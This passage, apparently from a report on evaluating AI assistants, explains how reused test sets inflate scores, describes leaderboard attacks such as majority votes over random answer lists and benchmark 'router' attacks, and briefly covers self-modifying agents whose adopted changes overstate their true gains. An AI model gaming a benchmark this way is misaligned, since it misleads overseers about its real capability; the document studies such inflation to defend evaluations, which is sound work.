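So far the company has fixed the list of versions before any test. In this case, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of one score on n questions missing the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k versions, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. If the company accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, it must allow for an error of up to √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n), which is of order √(log k / n). With 1,000 questions, that is 5.8 points for 20 versions and only 8.2 points for 20,000, because the logarithm grows slowly.

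The formula has to count every version the company might test. If the engineers look at version 1's score before building version 2, they might build a different version 2 for each of the 1,001 possible scores. That allows about a million possible third versions, and 1,001 to the power of 19 possible twentieth versions. The company will build only 20 of them, but which 20 depends on the questions, so the bound must cover them all. The logarithm of the count grows in proportion to k, and the error limit rises from order √(log k / n) to order √(k / n), apart from a factor of log n. For 20 versions and 1,000 questions, the limit rises from 5.8 points to about 26.

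*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that does damage on the scale of this upper limit, in a competition with yes-or-no questions and hidden answers. The attacker submits k lists of random answers and notes the scores. By luck, about half of the lists score 50% or more. The attacker keeps those and submits the majority answer among them for each question.

With 1,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the best single list will score about 55%. The lists that the attacker keeps are right about 51.3% of the time on average, but a majority vote of 500 such lists is right on about 71% of the questions. On fresh questions, the same method is right half the time. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, yet it raises the error from order √(log k / n) to order √(k / n).

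Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard (the ranking that competitors see). The attacker's score rose steeply on the leaderboard as submissions increased, but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 answers. Kaggle, the competition platform whose rules they imitated, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is much too fine to stop the attack.

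An attacker who exploits repeated use of a test gains most when each question has only two possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines how having more possible answers reduces overfitting. Hiding the exact scores may not help enough. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) gives a worked example in which a search program learns only whether each candidate did better or worse than a fixed reference on a small reused test. After six such comparisons, the theory guarantees an average inflation of at least about 3 points out of 100, and a simulation gave 14. The example assumes conditions that favour inflation.

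An engineer at the advice company might well try 50 small changes to the prompt, keep the ones that seemed to raise the score, and combine them. This has the same structure as the attack with random answers, which nobody at the company would attempt. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how much a routine procedure of this kind can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and used half for training and half as a holdout (a test set kept apart). Their imaginary analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label, checked each on the holdout, kept the 500 strongest whose correlations agreed on both halves, and combined them into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. The analyst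 had checked every attribute on separate data, as textbooks recommend, but the final score was misleading because it came from the same data.

### Answering less often

The safe remedy is to use fresh data at every step. But an earlier paper by Dwork's group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), notes that an analyst who divides a fixed data set among m steps has only about 1/m of it for each. If the company divided its 1,000 questions among 20 versions, each version would be tested on 50, and the standard error would rise from 1.16 to 5.2 points. Dwork and Blum, each with colleagues, looked for ways to reuse the whole set while releasing less information about it.

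The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, compares each version's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. For the advice company, the 400 tuning questions could play the part of the training data. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The keeper of the holdout sets a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget, say 10, and adds a little random noise to the threshold.
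2. The developer submits a version. The keeper computes its score on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, the keeper returns the training score, which the developer knew already.
4. If they differ by more, the keeper returns the holdout score with some noise added, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the keeper stops answering.

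As long as the two scores agree, the developer learns only that they agree. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no single question can noticeably change the keeper's answers, the developer can't fit a model to chance features of particular questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of versions a developer may submit can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number that overfit stays below roughly the square of that size.

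When the experiment was repeated with random labels, accuracy on the holdout was no longer inflated, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried information about the label. The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so it supports the method but not the exact guarantee.

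The method is too coarse for a test of 1,000 questions. The advice company needs to tell 84% from 85%, and a threshold of 4 points would hide that difference. If the keeper lowered the threshold to one point, the two scores would differ by more than that by chance in about two out of three tests, and the budget would soon run out.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best score, so the competitor does not find out whether the new version was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

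A second form of the Ladder does not require the organiser to choose a step. Instead, a new score must beat the best published score by at least one standard error of the difference between the two versions, calculated question by question. Suppose the best published score is 862 out of 1,000, and the two versions' marks differ on 54 questions, which is typical for a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then about 7.3 questions, so the new version has to score at least 870. If it scores 866, the leaderboard still shows 862. One standard error is a lenient requirement, and Blum and Hardt describe this form of the Ladder as a heuristic.

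The method works because a score can improve by a clear step only a limited number of times. With a step of 5 points, there can be at most about 20 improvements between 0 and 100%, however many versions people submit. Nearly every answer therefore repeats the one before it, which greatly slows the growth in the number of possible histories, and hence in the number of versions that the error bound must cover. Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), whatever the competitors do, and that no method can bring it below order (log k / n)^(1/2).

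The guarantee helps only when there are many submissions. With 1,000 questions and 20 versions, Blum and Hardt's formula limits the Ladder's error to about 30 points, compared with 26 points for ordinary scores. With 1,000 versions, the Ladder's limit is about 36 points, while ordinary scores have no meaningful limit. In the simulated attack, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee, with an error no larger than the best of k random lists would produce.

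Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's, and the few changes among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. Using the Ladder would therefore have done this competition little harm, although there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

Teams that share a test have to be counted as one competitor. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. If so, five groups of engineers who each get their own answers and compare notes would need about five times as many questions.

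Both remedies resemble a score freeze. Under the Ladder, an earlier result stays unchanged until a new version clearly beats it, just as version 1's frozen score remains the baseline for version 2. With the reusable holdout, the keeper hides the questions and decides in advance how often to use them. Unlike a freeze, which protects the old score from later work, these methods protect later scores by limiting what the developer sees.

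*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. It compares rules for deciding when an agent should adopt a change. Taking the best of several candidates produced a large gap between the measured and the true gain. One very cautious rule adopted only 1.3 changes per run with 2,000 test items and improved the agent by 2.35 points, while the paper's own method, REUSE, improved it by 7.02 points without measurable inflation of the gain. Any such rule has to balance the risk of adopting false improvements against the risk of missing real ones.

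### More than one notion of best

Blum and Hardt saw the Ladder as an explanation for why reused tests often cause less trouble than the theory allows. Researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when there is more than one way to be best.

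They consider a benchmark with d criteria, such as d tasks, which users may weight as they like. After each of k submissions, the benchmark must give a good estimate of the best score so far under any weighting a user requests. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed grows only with log k, as it does for a single score. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until there are a certain multiple of log k of them. The number of test questions is then of order √k, which is enough to answer every adaptive query accurately, and adding more criteria does not raise that order. This assumes that the organiser uses the best available method, including added noise. With plain scores, the number of test questions needed would be of order k.

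This happens because each weighting has its own record to break. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two tasks and three versions. The first version has an error rate of 10% on task A and 90% on task B, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% on A and 10% on B. If the tasks count equally, the second version beats the first by 10 points. If only task B counts, the third version beats both others by at least 30. Each version sets a clear record in turn and gets a new published score, which reveals something about the hidden questions. With a single ranking, there is soon no room for another clear record. With free choice of weights, the number of versions that can set clear records in succession grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Publishing only the name of the best version, without a score, does not remove the √k penalty.

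The number of clear records grows much more slowly if users may compare versions on only one criterion at a time. It is then about d divided by the step, so doubling the number of criteria only doubles the number of records. The advice company's five pass marks are closer to this case, because the company has fixed them and nobody may reweight them. But if it publishes the subset scores, anyone can combine them with any weights, and the harder case applies.

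Allouah and Duchi tested the idea on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They picked two good models that tended to fail on different questions and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns each question to one of the two models. With feedback by task, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless some earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on at least one. With a single overall score, the attacker saw a router's score only if it set a new record. The attacker then kept the routers that had looked good and built a final router that sends each question to the model most of them chose.

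They ran 250 trials for each benchmark, each with a different split into reused and held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best displayed overall score and the best score on held-out questions. In 90% of trials, the gap was at or below the figure shown.

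| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | Gap, feedback by task | Gap, single score | False winners, feedback by task | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
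| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No trial's final router came first on the held-out questions, so every first place on the reused questions was false. On HELM Capabilities, which included 68 real models, with feedback by task, the final router's average rank was between first and second on the reused questions and between fifth and sixth on the held-out ones.

The averages for the single score cover widely varying results. On HELM Lite, hardly any random router beat the best real model, so the attacker saw almost no scores. With feedback by task, the attacker saw the scores of nearly 13,000 routers. On LiveBench, only two or three routers on average set a new record, yet the attack still produced a false winner in 76% of trials. A vote among two or three routers can't add much, so most of those false wins probably come from the ordinary winner's curse on a test of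 only 204 questions.

Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, especially when the attacker saw only a single score. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to improve by more than half a point before the attacker saw any feedback, false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score and to 66.8% with feedback by task. Larger margins reduced them further but eventually also hid real improvements.

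These worst-case results do not show what happens in ordinary development. The theorem covers the most damaging possible sequence of submissions. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, nearly all of them random, solely to learn the chance features of the test. A team that tries 20 sensible changes is doing something very different, and the similarity of its versions will give it some protection. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the weakness matters in practice. They suggest finding out by tracing which comparisons developers used and checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh questions.

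### What to show the engineers

The advice company has good reason to score its subsets, since an overall score of 86.2% hid a failure on the non-English questions. The theory gives it no reason to stop, but does suggest that it should decide separately whether to compute subset scores and whether to show them to engineers.

The counting argument from earlier in this section gives rough estimates of this. Suppose the company tests five versions in succession on the same 1,000 questions, and the engineers learn about the questions only from the reports in the first column. The company can then be 95% confident that no version's overall score is off by more than the amount in the last column.

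| What the engineers learn after each test | Possible reports | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the version may be released; testing ends at the first pass | 2 | 5.1 points |
| Pass or fail on each of the five marks | 32 | 9.4 points |
| The overall score | 1,001 | 12.5 points |
| The scores on the four subsets and on the other 800 questions | 5.4 billion | 21.6 points |
| The mark on every question | 2 to the power of 1,000 | none |

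Actual errors will usually be far smaller than these limits. The limit in the first row is the same as for five versions fixed beforehand, because the engineers try another version only after a failure. The only report they can have seen by then is "fail", so they could have written down all five versions in advance. Each extra detail in the report increases the number of things they might do next, and subset scores increase it far more than the overall score does.

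The safety officer needs every subset score from the sealed test to decide on a release, and can see them all because the officer does not build the next version. The engineers would receive only a pass or a fail from that test. They can have as many subset scores and as much detail as they like from the tuning questions, provided these include enough medical, legal and non-English questions to be useful.

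If version 2 does well on the tuning questions but fails the sealed test, the engineers won't know what to repair. The company could then open the sealed test, let the engineers read every answer, and move the questions to the tuning set. The next version would need 1,000 new questions for its sealed test. Part A of the registration should state who may open the test and after how many failures.

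## The statistics of pass marks for subsets and for the whole

If version 2 fails the sealed test, the company has to pay for another 1,000 questions before it can try again. Before registering its five marks, it should work out how often they would fail an assistant that deserves to pass, and how often they would pass one that does not. These two rates depend on all the marks together and can be very different from the rates for any single mark. The figures for the advice company in this section are calculations, not observations of a real developer.

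### Five marks and one decision

Suppose the 50 questions in a subset are a random sample of what users of that kind might ask, and the assistant would answer a share p of all such questions acceptably. The chance of exactly k acceptable answers is C(50, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(50 − k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 50. Adding this up for k from 40 to 50 gives the chance of passing the subset. The four subsets contain different questions, so luck in one is independent of luck in the others. The chance of passing all four is therefore the product of the chances of passing each one.

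| True accuracy in the subset | Passes one subset (40 of 50) | Passes all four, if equally accurate in each | Passes one subset at least once in three fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | under 0.01% | 22% |
| 75% | 26% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 58% | 12% | 93% |
| 85% | 88% | 60% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | over 99.9% |

An assistant with a true accuracy of 85% in every subset is five points above the company's 80% pass mark, but it still fails at least one subset in 40% of tests. The lowest of its four scores averages about 80%. An assistant with a true accuracy of 75% in one subset passes that subset about one time in four.

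Version 1's score of 37 on the non-English questions is a reason to worry, but a weaker one than it seems if one looks only at that subset. If its true accuracy there were 85%, it would score 37 or less only 3% of the time. But the company would have reacted the same way to a 37 in any of the four subsets, and an assistant with a true accuracy of 85% in all of them has about an 11% chance of scoring that low in at least one.

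Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires made up of several subscales. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, simulated people taking a test with a cut-off one standard deviation below the mean. They counted how many scored within a fifth of a standard deviation of the pass/fail boundary, close enough that a small measurement error could misclassify them. These people made up about 9% of the sample with one subscale, 16% with two uncorrelated subscales, and as many as 25% with four. When the two subscales had a correlation of 0.85, the share was 10% instead of 16%. Kroc and Olvera Astivia recommend setting the cut-offs jointly, whereas test designers usually set them one subscale at a time.

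### Four rules compared

The company could combine its scores in several ways. It could require only an overall score of 850 out of 1,000. It could keep its present rule, which also requires 40 out of 50 in every subset. It could take a weighted average in which the four subsets and the remaining 800 questions each count for a fifth, with a pass mark of, say, 83%. Or it could require 850 overall and at least 35 out of 50 in each subset.

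The table gives the chance that each of four invented assistants passes under each of the four rules. All four have a true accuracy of 90% on the other 800 questions and differ only in their accuracy on the subsets. Only the assistant in the first row should pass by the company's standard of 80% in each subset.

| True accuracy in the subsets | Overall mark only | Overall mark and every subset | Weighted average | Overall mark and lower floors |
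|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% in all four | over 99.9% | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 75% in one, 85% in three | over 99.9% | 18% | 69% | 83% |
| 60% in one, 95% in three | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 99% | 10% |
| 75% in all four | 97% | 0.5% | 2% | 49% |

The overall mark is almost useless for finding weak subsets, because the four subsets together make up only a fifth of the questions. The assistant in the third row answers 40% of one group's questions badly, yet its true overall accuracy is 89.25%, slightly higher than the good assistant's 89%.

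A weighted average detects a weakness that affects all the subsets but lets strong subsets make up for a bad one. Raising the pass mark doesn't fix this, since at 85% the good assistant would pass 70% of the time and the assistant with the 60% subset would pass 87% of the time. Medical-school examiners call this kind of averaging compensatory scoring. One advantage, which Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) point out in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, is that a total over many questions is more reliable than any of its parts. When a candidate must pass every part, a single unreliable part can make the whole decision unreliable.

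Subset floors of 70% catch the serious failure in the third row in 90% of tests and almost never block the good assistant, but they miss most cases where a subset is at 75%. This may suit a company that regards 75% as disappointing and 60% as dangerous. The present rule is the only one of the four that usually stops all three bad assistants, but it also stops the good one in 40% of tests.

An assistant can still pass a subset despite being weak on part of it. If 40 of the 50 non-English questions are in Spanish and 10 are in Vietnamese, an assistant that is right 90% of the time in Spanish and 40% in Vietnamese is 80% accurate on the subset and will pass more often than not.

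Version 1 failed under the present rule but would have passed under each of the other three, with a weighted average of 83.4%.

### All must pass, or any one may

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives the example of a buyer of upholstery fabric, for which an American standard sets nine requirements, including strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately, using a test that passes a substandard property with probability at most α, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger proves that the chance of accepting a bad fabric is then also at most α, however many properties there are. A bad fabric has at least one substandard property, and the buyer can accept it only if it passes the test for that property. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test.

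False passes are most likely when one property is just below its standard and all the others are excellent. If several properties are poor, the fabric has to pass several tests by chance. For the advice company, the worst case is an assistant just under 80% on, say, legal questions and nearly perfect elsewhere. It passes about 58% of the time, which is how often a true accuracy of 80% produces a score of at least 40. Requiring every subset to pass keeps the false-pass rate from growing with the number of subsets, but the rate can still be high if each test is lenient.

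Drug regulators use the same reasoning when a medicine has to improve two or more outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. For acute migraine, these may be the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), requires no stricter test for each endpoint, because the drug must pass on all of them to succeed. But it warns about the loss of power, which is the chance that an effective drug will pass. A trial with 80% power for each of two independent endpoints has only 64% power for both, and it needs about 90% for each to have roughly 80% for both. The FDA advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, and the advice company has four subsets and an overall mark.

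Relaxing each test a little can recover some of the lost power. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) allows for this, and Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, argue that the FDA may be stricter than it needs to be. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, and each test has a false-pass rate of 2.5%, the drug passes both only 0.0625% of the time. Each test could have a false-pass rate of about 15.8%, and the drug would still pass both only 2.5% of the time.

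Their calculation holds for a drug that is useless on both endpoints. But a drug that works very well on one and not at all on the other would pass about 16% of the time under the looser tests, as Berger's worst case implies. The FDA rejects looser tests because it wants evidence of an effect on each endpoint. The FDA's position seems better for subsets, because the company created them to find an assistant that is good in general but bad for one group of users.

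If success on any one endpoint is enough, false passes become more likely, because each additional endpoint gives a useless drug another chance to pass. The FDA calculates that with a false-pass rate of 2.5% per endpoint, the overall rate is about 7% for three independent endpoints and 22% for ten. Power is less of a problem. According to *Sample Size Estimation using a Latent Variable Model* (2019), a trial of this kind should need fewer patients than one that must succeed on every endpoint. Designers usually compensate for the extra false passes with a stricter test for each endpoint. *BOP2-ENR* (2026), a trial design that also chooses between all patients and a subgroup, needed a cut-off of 0.970 to 0.985 when either of two criteria could establish that a drug works, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 for a single criterion.

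An assistant with 75% accuracy on each of four subsets would pass at least one about 70% of the time, so no sensible company would release an assistant because it passed one of the four. But a company does the same thing less visibly when it scores the test with three grading methods and uses whichever gives a pass.

### Setting the mark from the error

So far the pass mark of 40 has been the required accuracy multiplied by the number of questions. The company could instead choose the mark based on the error rate it is willing to accept. Suppose it wants an assistant whose true accuracy in a subset is 80% or less to pass that subset at most 5% of the time. An assistant at exactly 80% scores 44 or more about 10% of the time and 45 or more 4.8% of the time, so the mark has to be 45.

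Requiring 45 out of 50 is equivalent to requiring the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit to reach 80%. This limit is the lowest true accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the score, or more precisely, the accuracy at which a score at least this high would occur 5% of the time. Version 1 answered 41 legal questions correctly, which gives a limit of about 71%. Its best subset score, 44, gives a limit just under 78%, so none of the four subsets would have passed. The overall score of 862 would also have failed, since its limit is 84.3%. The company would have needed 869.

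The choice between the two rules depends on who should bear the uncertainty. If the score itself has to reach 80%, users bear much of the risk, because an assistant with a true accuracy of exactly 80% passes slightly more often than not. If the lower limit has to reach 80%, the developer bears the risk. With 50 questions per subset that risk is large, as an assistant with a true accuracy of 90% would get the required 45 answers right in a given subset only 62% of the time, and in all four only 14% of the time. With 400 questions per subset, the pass mark would fall from 90% to 83.5%, and the same assistant would almost always pass.

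A company more worried about false failures could fail an assistant only when the upper confidence limit for its score is below 80%, which is fairly clear evidence that it is below standard. The registration should state which of these rules "at least 80%" means.

With a capability trigger, the cautious choice is to act when the upper limit reaches the trigger. Suppose the trigger is 30 of the 100 hacking exercises. A model that can truly solve 30% of such exercises has about a 46% chance of solving 29 or fewer, and the company would miss it if it waited for a score of 30. To keep the chance of missing it below 5%, the company has to act at a score of 23. It would therefore have to act on the model that solved 24, even before considering whether better prompts could have raised that score.

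### How many questions a subset needs

To tell 75% from 85%, the company needs a test that an assistant at 75% seldom passes and one at 85% seldom fails. Let p₀ be the lower accuracy and p₁ the higher, and let z_α and z_β be the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the two error rates it will accept. The usual approximation for the number of questions is

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

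If both error rates are 5%, both z values are 1.645 and n is about 169. The number of questions needed is slightly higher in practice because the pass mark must be a whole number of acceptable answers. With 180 questions and a pass mark of 145, both error rates are just under 5%. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the accuracies, so telling 78% from 82% with the same error rates would take over 1,000 questions.

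The next table keeps the mark at 80% and varies the size of the subsets.

| Questions per subset | An assistant at 75% passes the subset | An assistant at 85% passes the subset | An assistant at 85% everywhere passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 88% | 60% |
| 100 | 15% | 93% | 76% |
| 200 | 6% | 98% | 91% |
| 400 | 1% | 99.7% | 99% |

The company's present test uses 800 of its 1,000 questions on the part with no pass mark of its own. It could instead give 200 questions to each of the four subsets and 200 to everything else, keeping the total at 1,000. The overall score should then weight each of the five parts by its share of actual use, or the 85% pass mark would mean something different from before. The overall estimate would become less precise, but the present test estimates the overall score far more precisely than the subset scores, and the subsets are where problems are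 expected.

Sometimes a subset is so small that its score is of little use for any decision. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) found this with image classifiers that give a short list of possible labels. It measured how often the list contained the right label in the class with the lowest rate. With fewer than roughly 35 test images per class, no method could show an improvement, not even a hypothetical one that had seen the right answers. Most classes in two collections of plant and animal photographs had fewer images than that. The figure of 35 is specific to this measure and these data, but the result shows that a low score for the worst subset may come from having too few test items, which a developer could easily mistake for a fault in the model.

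Adding gates also means that each one must be more precise. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* proposes three gates at each of four stages in an AI system's life, covering measured performance, legal and procedural compliance, and environmental impact. If a good system had a 95% chance of passing each of these 12 gates independently, it would pass all of them 54% of the time. The proposal has not been tested in practice, and the real figure might be much higher because compliance checks should depend less on chance than a sample of 50 questions does.

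### Guardrails against getting worse

A fixed mark compares version 2 with a standard, not with version 1. If the medical score fell from 43 to 40, version 2 would still pass. Companies that run online experiments deal with this by naming both the metrics they want to improve and the metrics they don't want to damage, which are called guardrail metrics. In an example from Spotify, a product change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music, and the company also checks that they do not listen to fewer podcasts.

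Spotify's rule for combining such results appears in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024). The company releases a change only if all of the following hold:

1. At least one success metric has improved by a statistically significant amount.
2. For every guardrail metric, the data rule out a decline larger than a margin chosen in advance.
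3. No metric has become significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment itself has failed, such as whether users were split between the two groups in the intended proportions.

The rule combines both kinds of test. A change needs to pass on only one of the S success metrics, so each must be tested at a false-pass rate of α/S. It must pass all G guardrails, so each can be tested at the full α, but the experiment must be large enough to give each guardrail a false-failure rate of β/(G + 1), where β is the rate the company accepts for the whole decision. Without this correction, if ten independent guardrails each had 80% power, a harmless change would pass all of them less than 11% of the time (0.8^10). Adding conditions 3 and 4 requires a further correction.

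Conditions 2 and 3 treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If version 2 scores 38 out of 50 on the medical subset, down from 43, the fall of 10 points is not statistically significant at the 5% level on two separate samples of 50, so condition 3 does not block the release. Condition 2 with a margin of five points does. It would do so even if the two versions had equal scores, because samples of 50 could not rule out a real decline of nearly 12 points. A company that relies on condition 3 alone can avoid detecting declines by keeping its subsets small.

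Suppose the company wants version 2 to improve on non-English questions, and sets guardrails for medical questions, legal questions, questions from minors and all other questions, each with a margin of five points. To get 80% power for the whole decision, it needs 96% power for each metric under Schultzberg and colleagues' correction. If accuracy is around 85% and each version gets a separate sample, the company needs roughly 1,200 questions per guardrail. If it puts the same fresh questions to both versions, and the two versions' marks correlate at 0.8, it needs about 240. The smaller sample is another reason to keep version 1 in working order after freezing its scores.

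Schultzberg and colleagues also discuss the main alternative, an overall evaluation criterion, which is a single metric that may be a weighted combination of several. Finding a good one takes long research and agreement across the organisation, and the results can be hard to interpret. Composite endpoints in medicine are similar, for instance the first heart attack, stroke or death. The FDA warns that a drug can improve the composite by preventing the less serious events while making a more serious one more common, so it wants the components reported separately. The weighted average in the earlier table has the same problem when three excellent subsets outweigh a terrible one.

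### What engineers will work on

None of the works cited in this section followed a development team to see how pass marks changed its priorities. The incentives, however, can be calculated. Raising a subset's true accuracy by five points does the following to its chance of passing:

| Improvement in true accuracy | Chance of passing the subset |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 65% | from 0.2% to 1.6% |
| From 70% to 75% | from 8% to 26% |
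| From 75% to 80% | from 26% to 58% |
| From 80% to 85% | from 58% to 88% |
| From 90% to 95% | from 99% to nearly 100% |

The same improvement is worth over 20 times as much to a team whose subset is at 75% as to one whose subset is at 60%. If the launch is two weeks away, the engineers will work on whichever subset is just below its mark. This is often sensible, since the marks are supposed to indicate where improvement matters, but it is worse for users in a subset at 60%, where a five-point improvement would prevent just as many bad answers.

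Accuracy well above the pass mark adds almost nothing to the chance of passing, so the team may give up some of that accuracy. Suppose a training change raises the true accuracy on non-English questions from 75% to 80% and lowers it on medical questions from 95% to 90%. The average of the two stays the same and the number of bad medical answers doubles, yet the chance of passing both subsets rises from 26% to 58%. A guardrail on the medical subset would discourage this trade if the subset were large enough to detect the decline.

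The other rules would lead engineers to work on different questions. With only an overall mark, a percentage point gained on the 800 other questions raises the total 16 times as much as one gained in a subset, so engineers would have little reason to work on the subsets. With the equally weighted average, a percentage point counts the same in every part, so the team will look for the one that is easiest to gain. With lower floors, the team would probably focus on the worst subsets until they reach 70%, then return to the 800 questions to raise the overall mark.

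Hiding the sealed test's subset scores from the engineers doesn't remove these incentives, because the engineers can estimate the assistant's accuracy in each subset from their tuning questions.

The company could also improve its chance of passing a small subset by changing one line of the prompt, registering the result as version 2.1 and trying again. An assistant at 75% has a 60% chance of passing a subset in three attempts even with new questions each time, so changing the questions doesn't solve this problem.

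Universities openly allow such repeats. Möltner and colleagues analysed the results of 147 medical students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one, and could repeat each of them twice. Using a statistical model fitted to the scores, they estimated that only about half of the students who lacked the required knowledge would ultimately fail. They assumed that students learned nothing between attempts, whereas real students presumably study. The assumption is more realistic for an AI assistant that is retested after one line of its prompt is changed.

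If the company wants to allow three attempts, it can raise the subset mark from 40 to 42. An assistant at 75% then passes at least once in three attempts about 25% of the time, and one at 85% does so about 96% of the time. But three attempts use 150 questions. If the company instead asked all 150 at once and set the mark at 120, the assistant at 85% would still pass about 96% of the time, while the one at 75% would pass only about 9% of the time.

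## Experiments on tuning to the test and on pre-registration

In theory, a team can get a weak assistant past its pass mark by testing enough versions of it. How much the team gains in practice depends on how real models behave. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the gain for one common kind of tuning.

### Choosing settings by their test score

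Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of examples. Textbooks tell developers to choose them on a validation set and never on the test set. To find out what breaking the rule gains, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using five benchmarks and eight model designs on each. For every design they repeated these steps 30 times:

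1. Split the data afresh into training, validation and test parts.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the highest validation score and, separately, the model with the highest test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two picks.

Both picks come from the same 30 models, so any difference between them comes from the rule for choosing. In the table, the gain is the test score of the second pick minus that of the first, averaged over the 30 repeats. Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the first pick's test score over the same repeats.

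| Benchmark | Average gain, lowest to highest of eight designs | Repeats with no gain | Designs whose gain was below run-to-run variation | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% | 8 of 8 | none |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% | 8 of 8 | none |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% | 4 of 8 | one neighbouring pair |
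| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 26% | 7 of 8 | none |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 20% | 8 of 8 | one neighbouring pair |

Fregonara and colleagues report results for the first three benchmarks in their main text. On these benchmarks, the gain was smaller than run-to-run variation for 20 of the 24 pairs of design and benchmark. The two pairs of models that changed places already had nearly equal scores.

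The gain was statistically significant for every design on every benchmark. This was almost inevitable, because the highest test score among 30 models can't be lower than the test score of the model chosen on the validation set. By the researchers' criterion, a design reaches significance once the two chosen models have different test scores in about 4 of its 30 repeats. The size of the gain is more informative. It was usually small, because one combination of settings often did best on both the validation and test sets. In nearly all the repeats with no gain, the two rules had picked the same model.

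The researchers also tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models on a separate collection of 2,000 similar images. The models picked by test score did about as well on these images as those picked by validation score, so the gain on the original test set was adaptive overfitting. Choosing settings by test score raised accuracy on that set by at most a tenth as much as training directly on the test examples, which brought accuracy close to 100%.

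### A small gain and a fixed pass mark

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-set tuning is much less dangerous than the theory suggests, and that researchers should report it openly. They point out that many widely used programs already do this. Because the official test answers are often secret, researchers choose their settings on the one labelled set they have and report their score on it too. If everyone does this, all the scores rise by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

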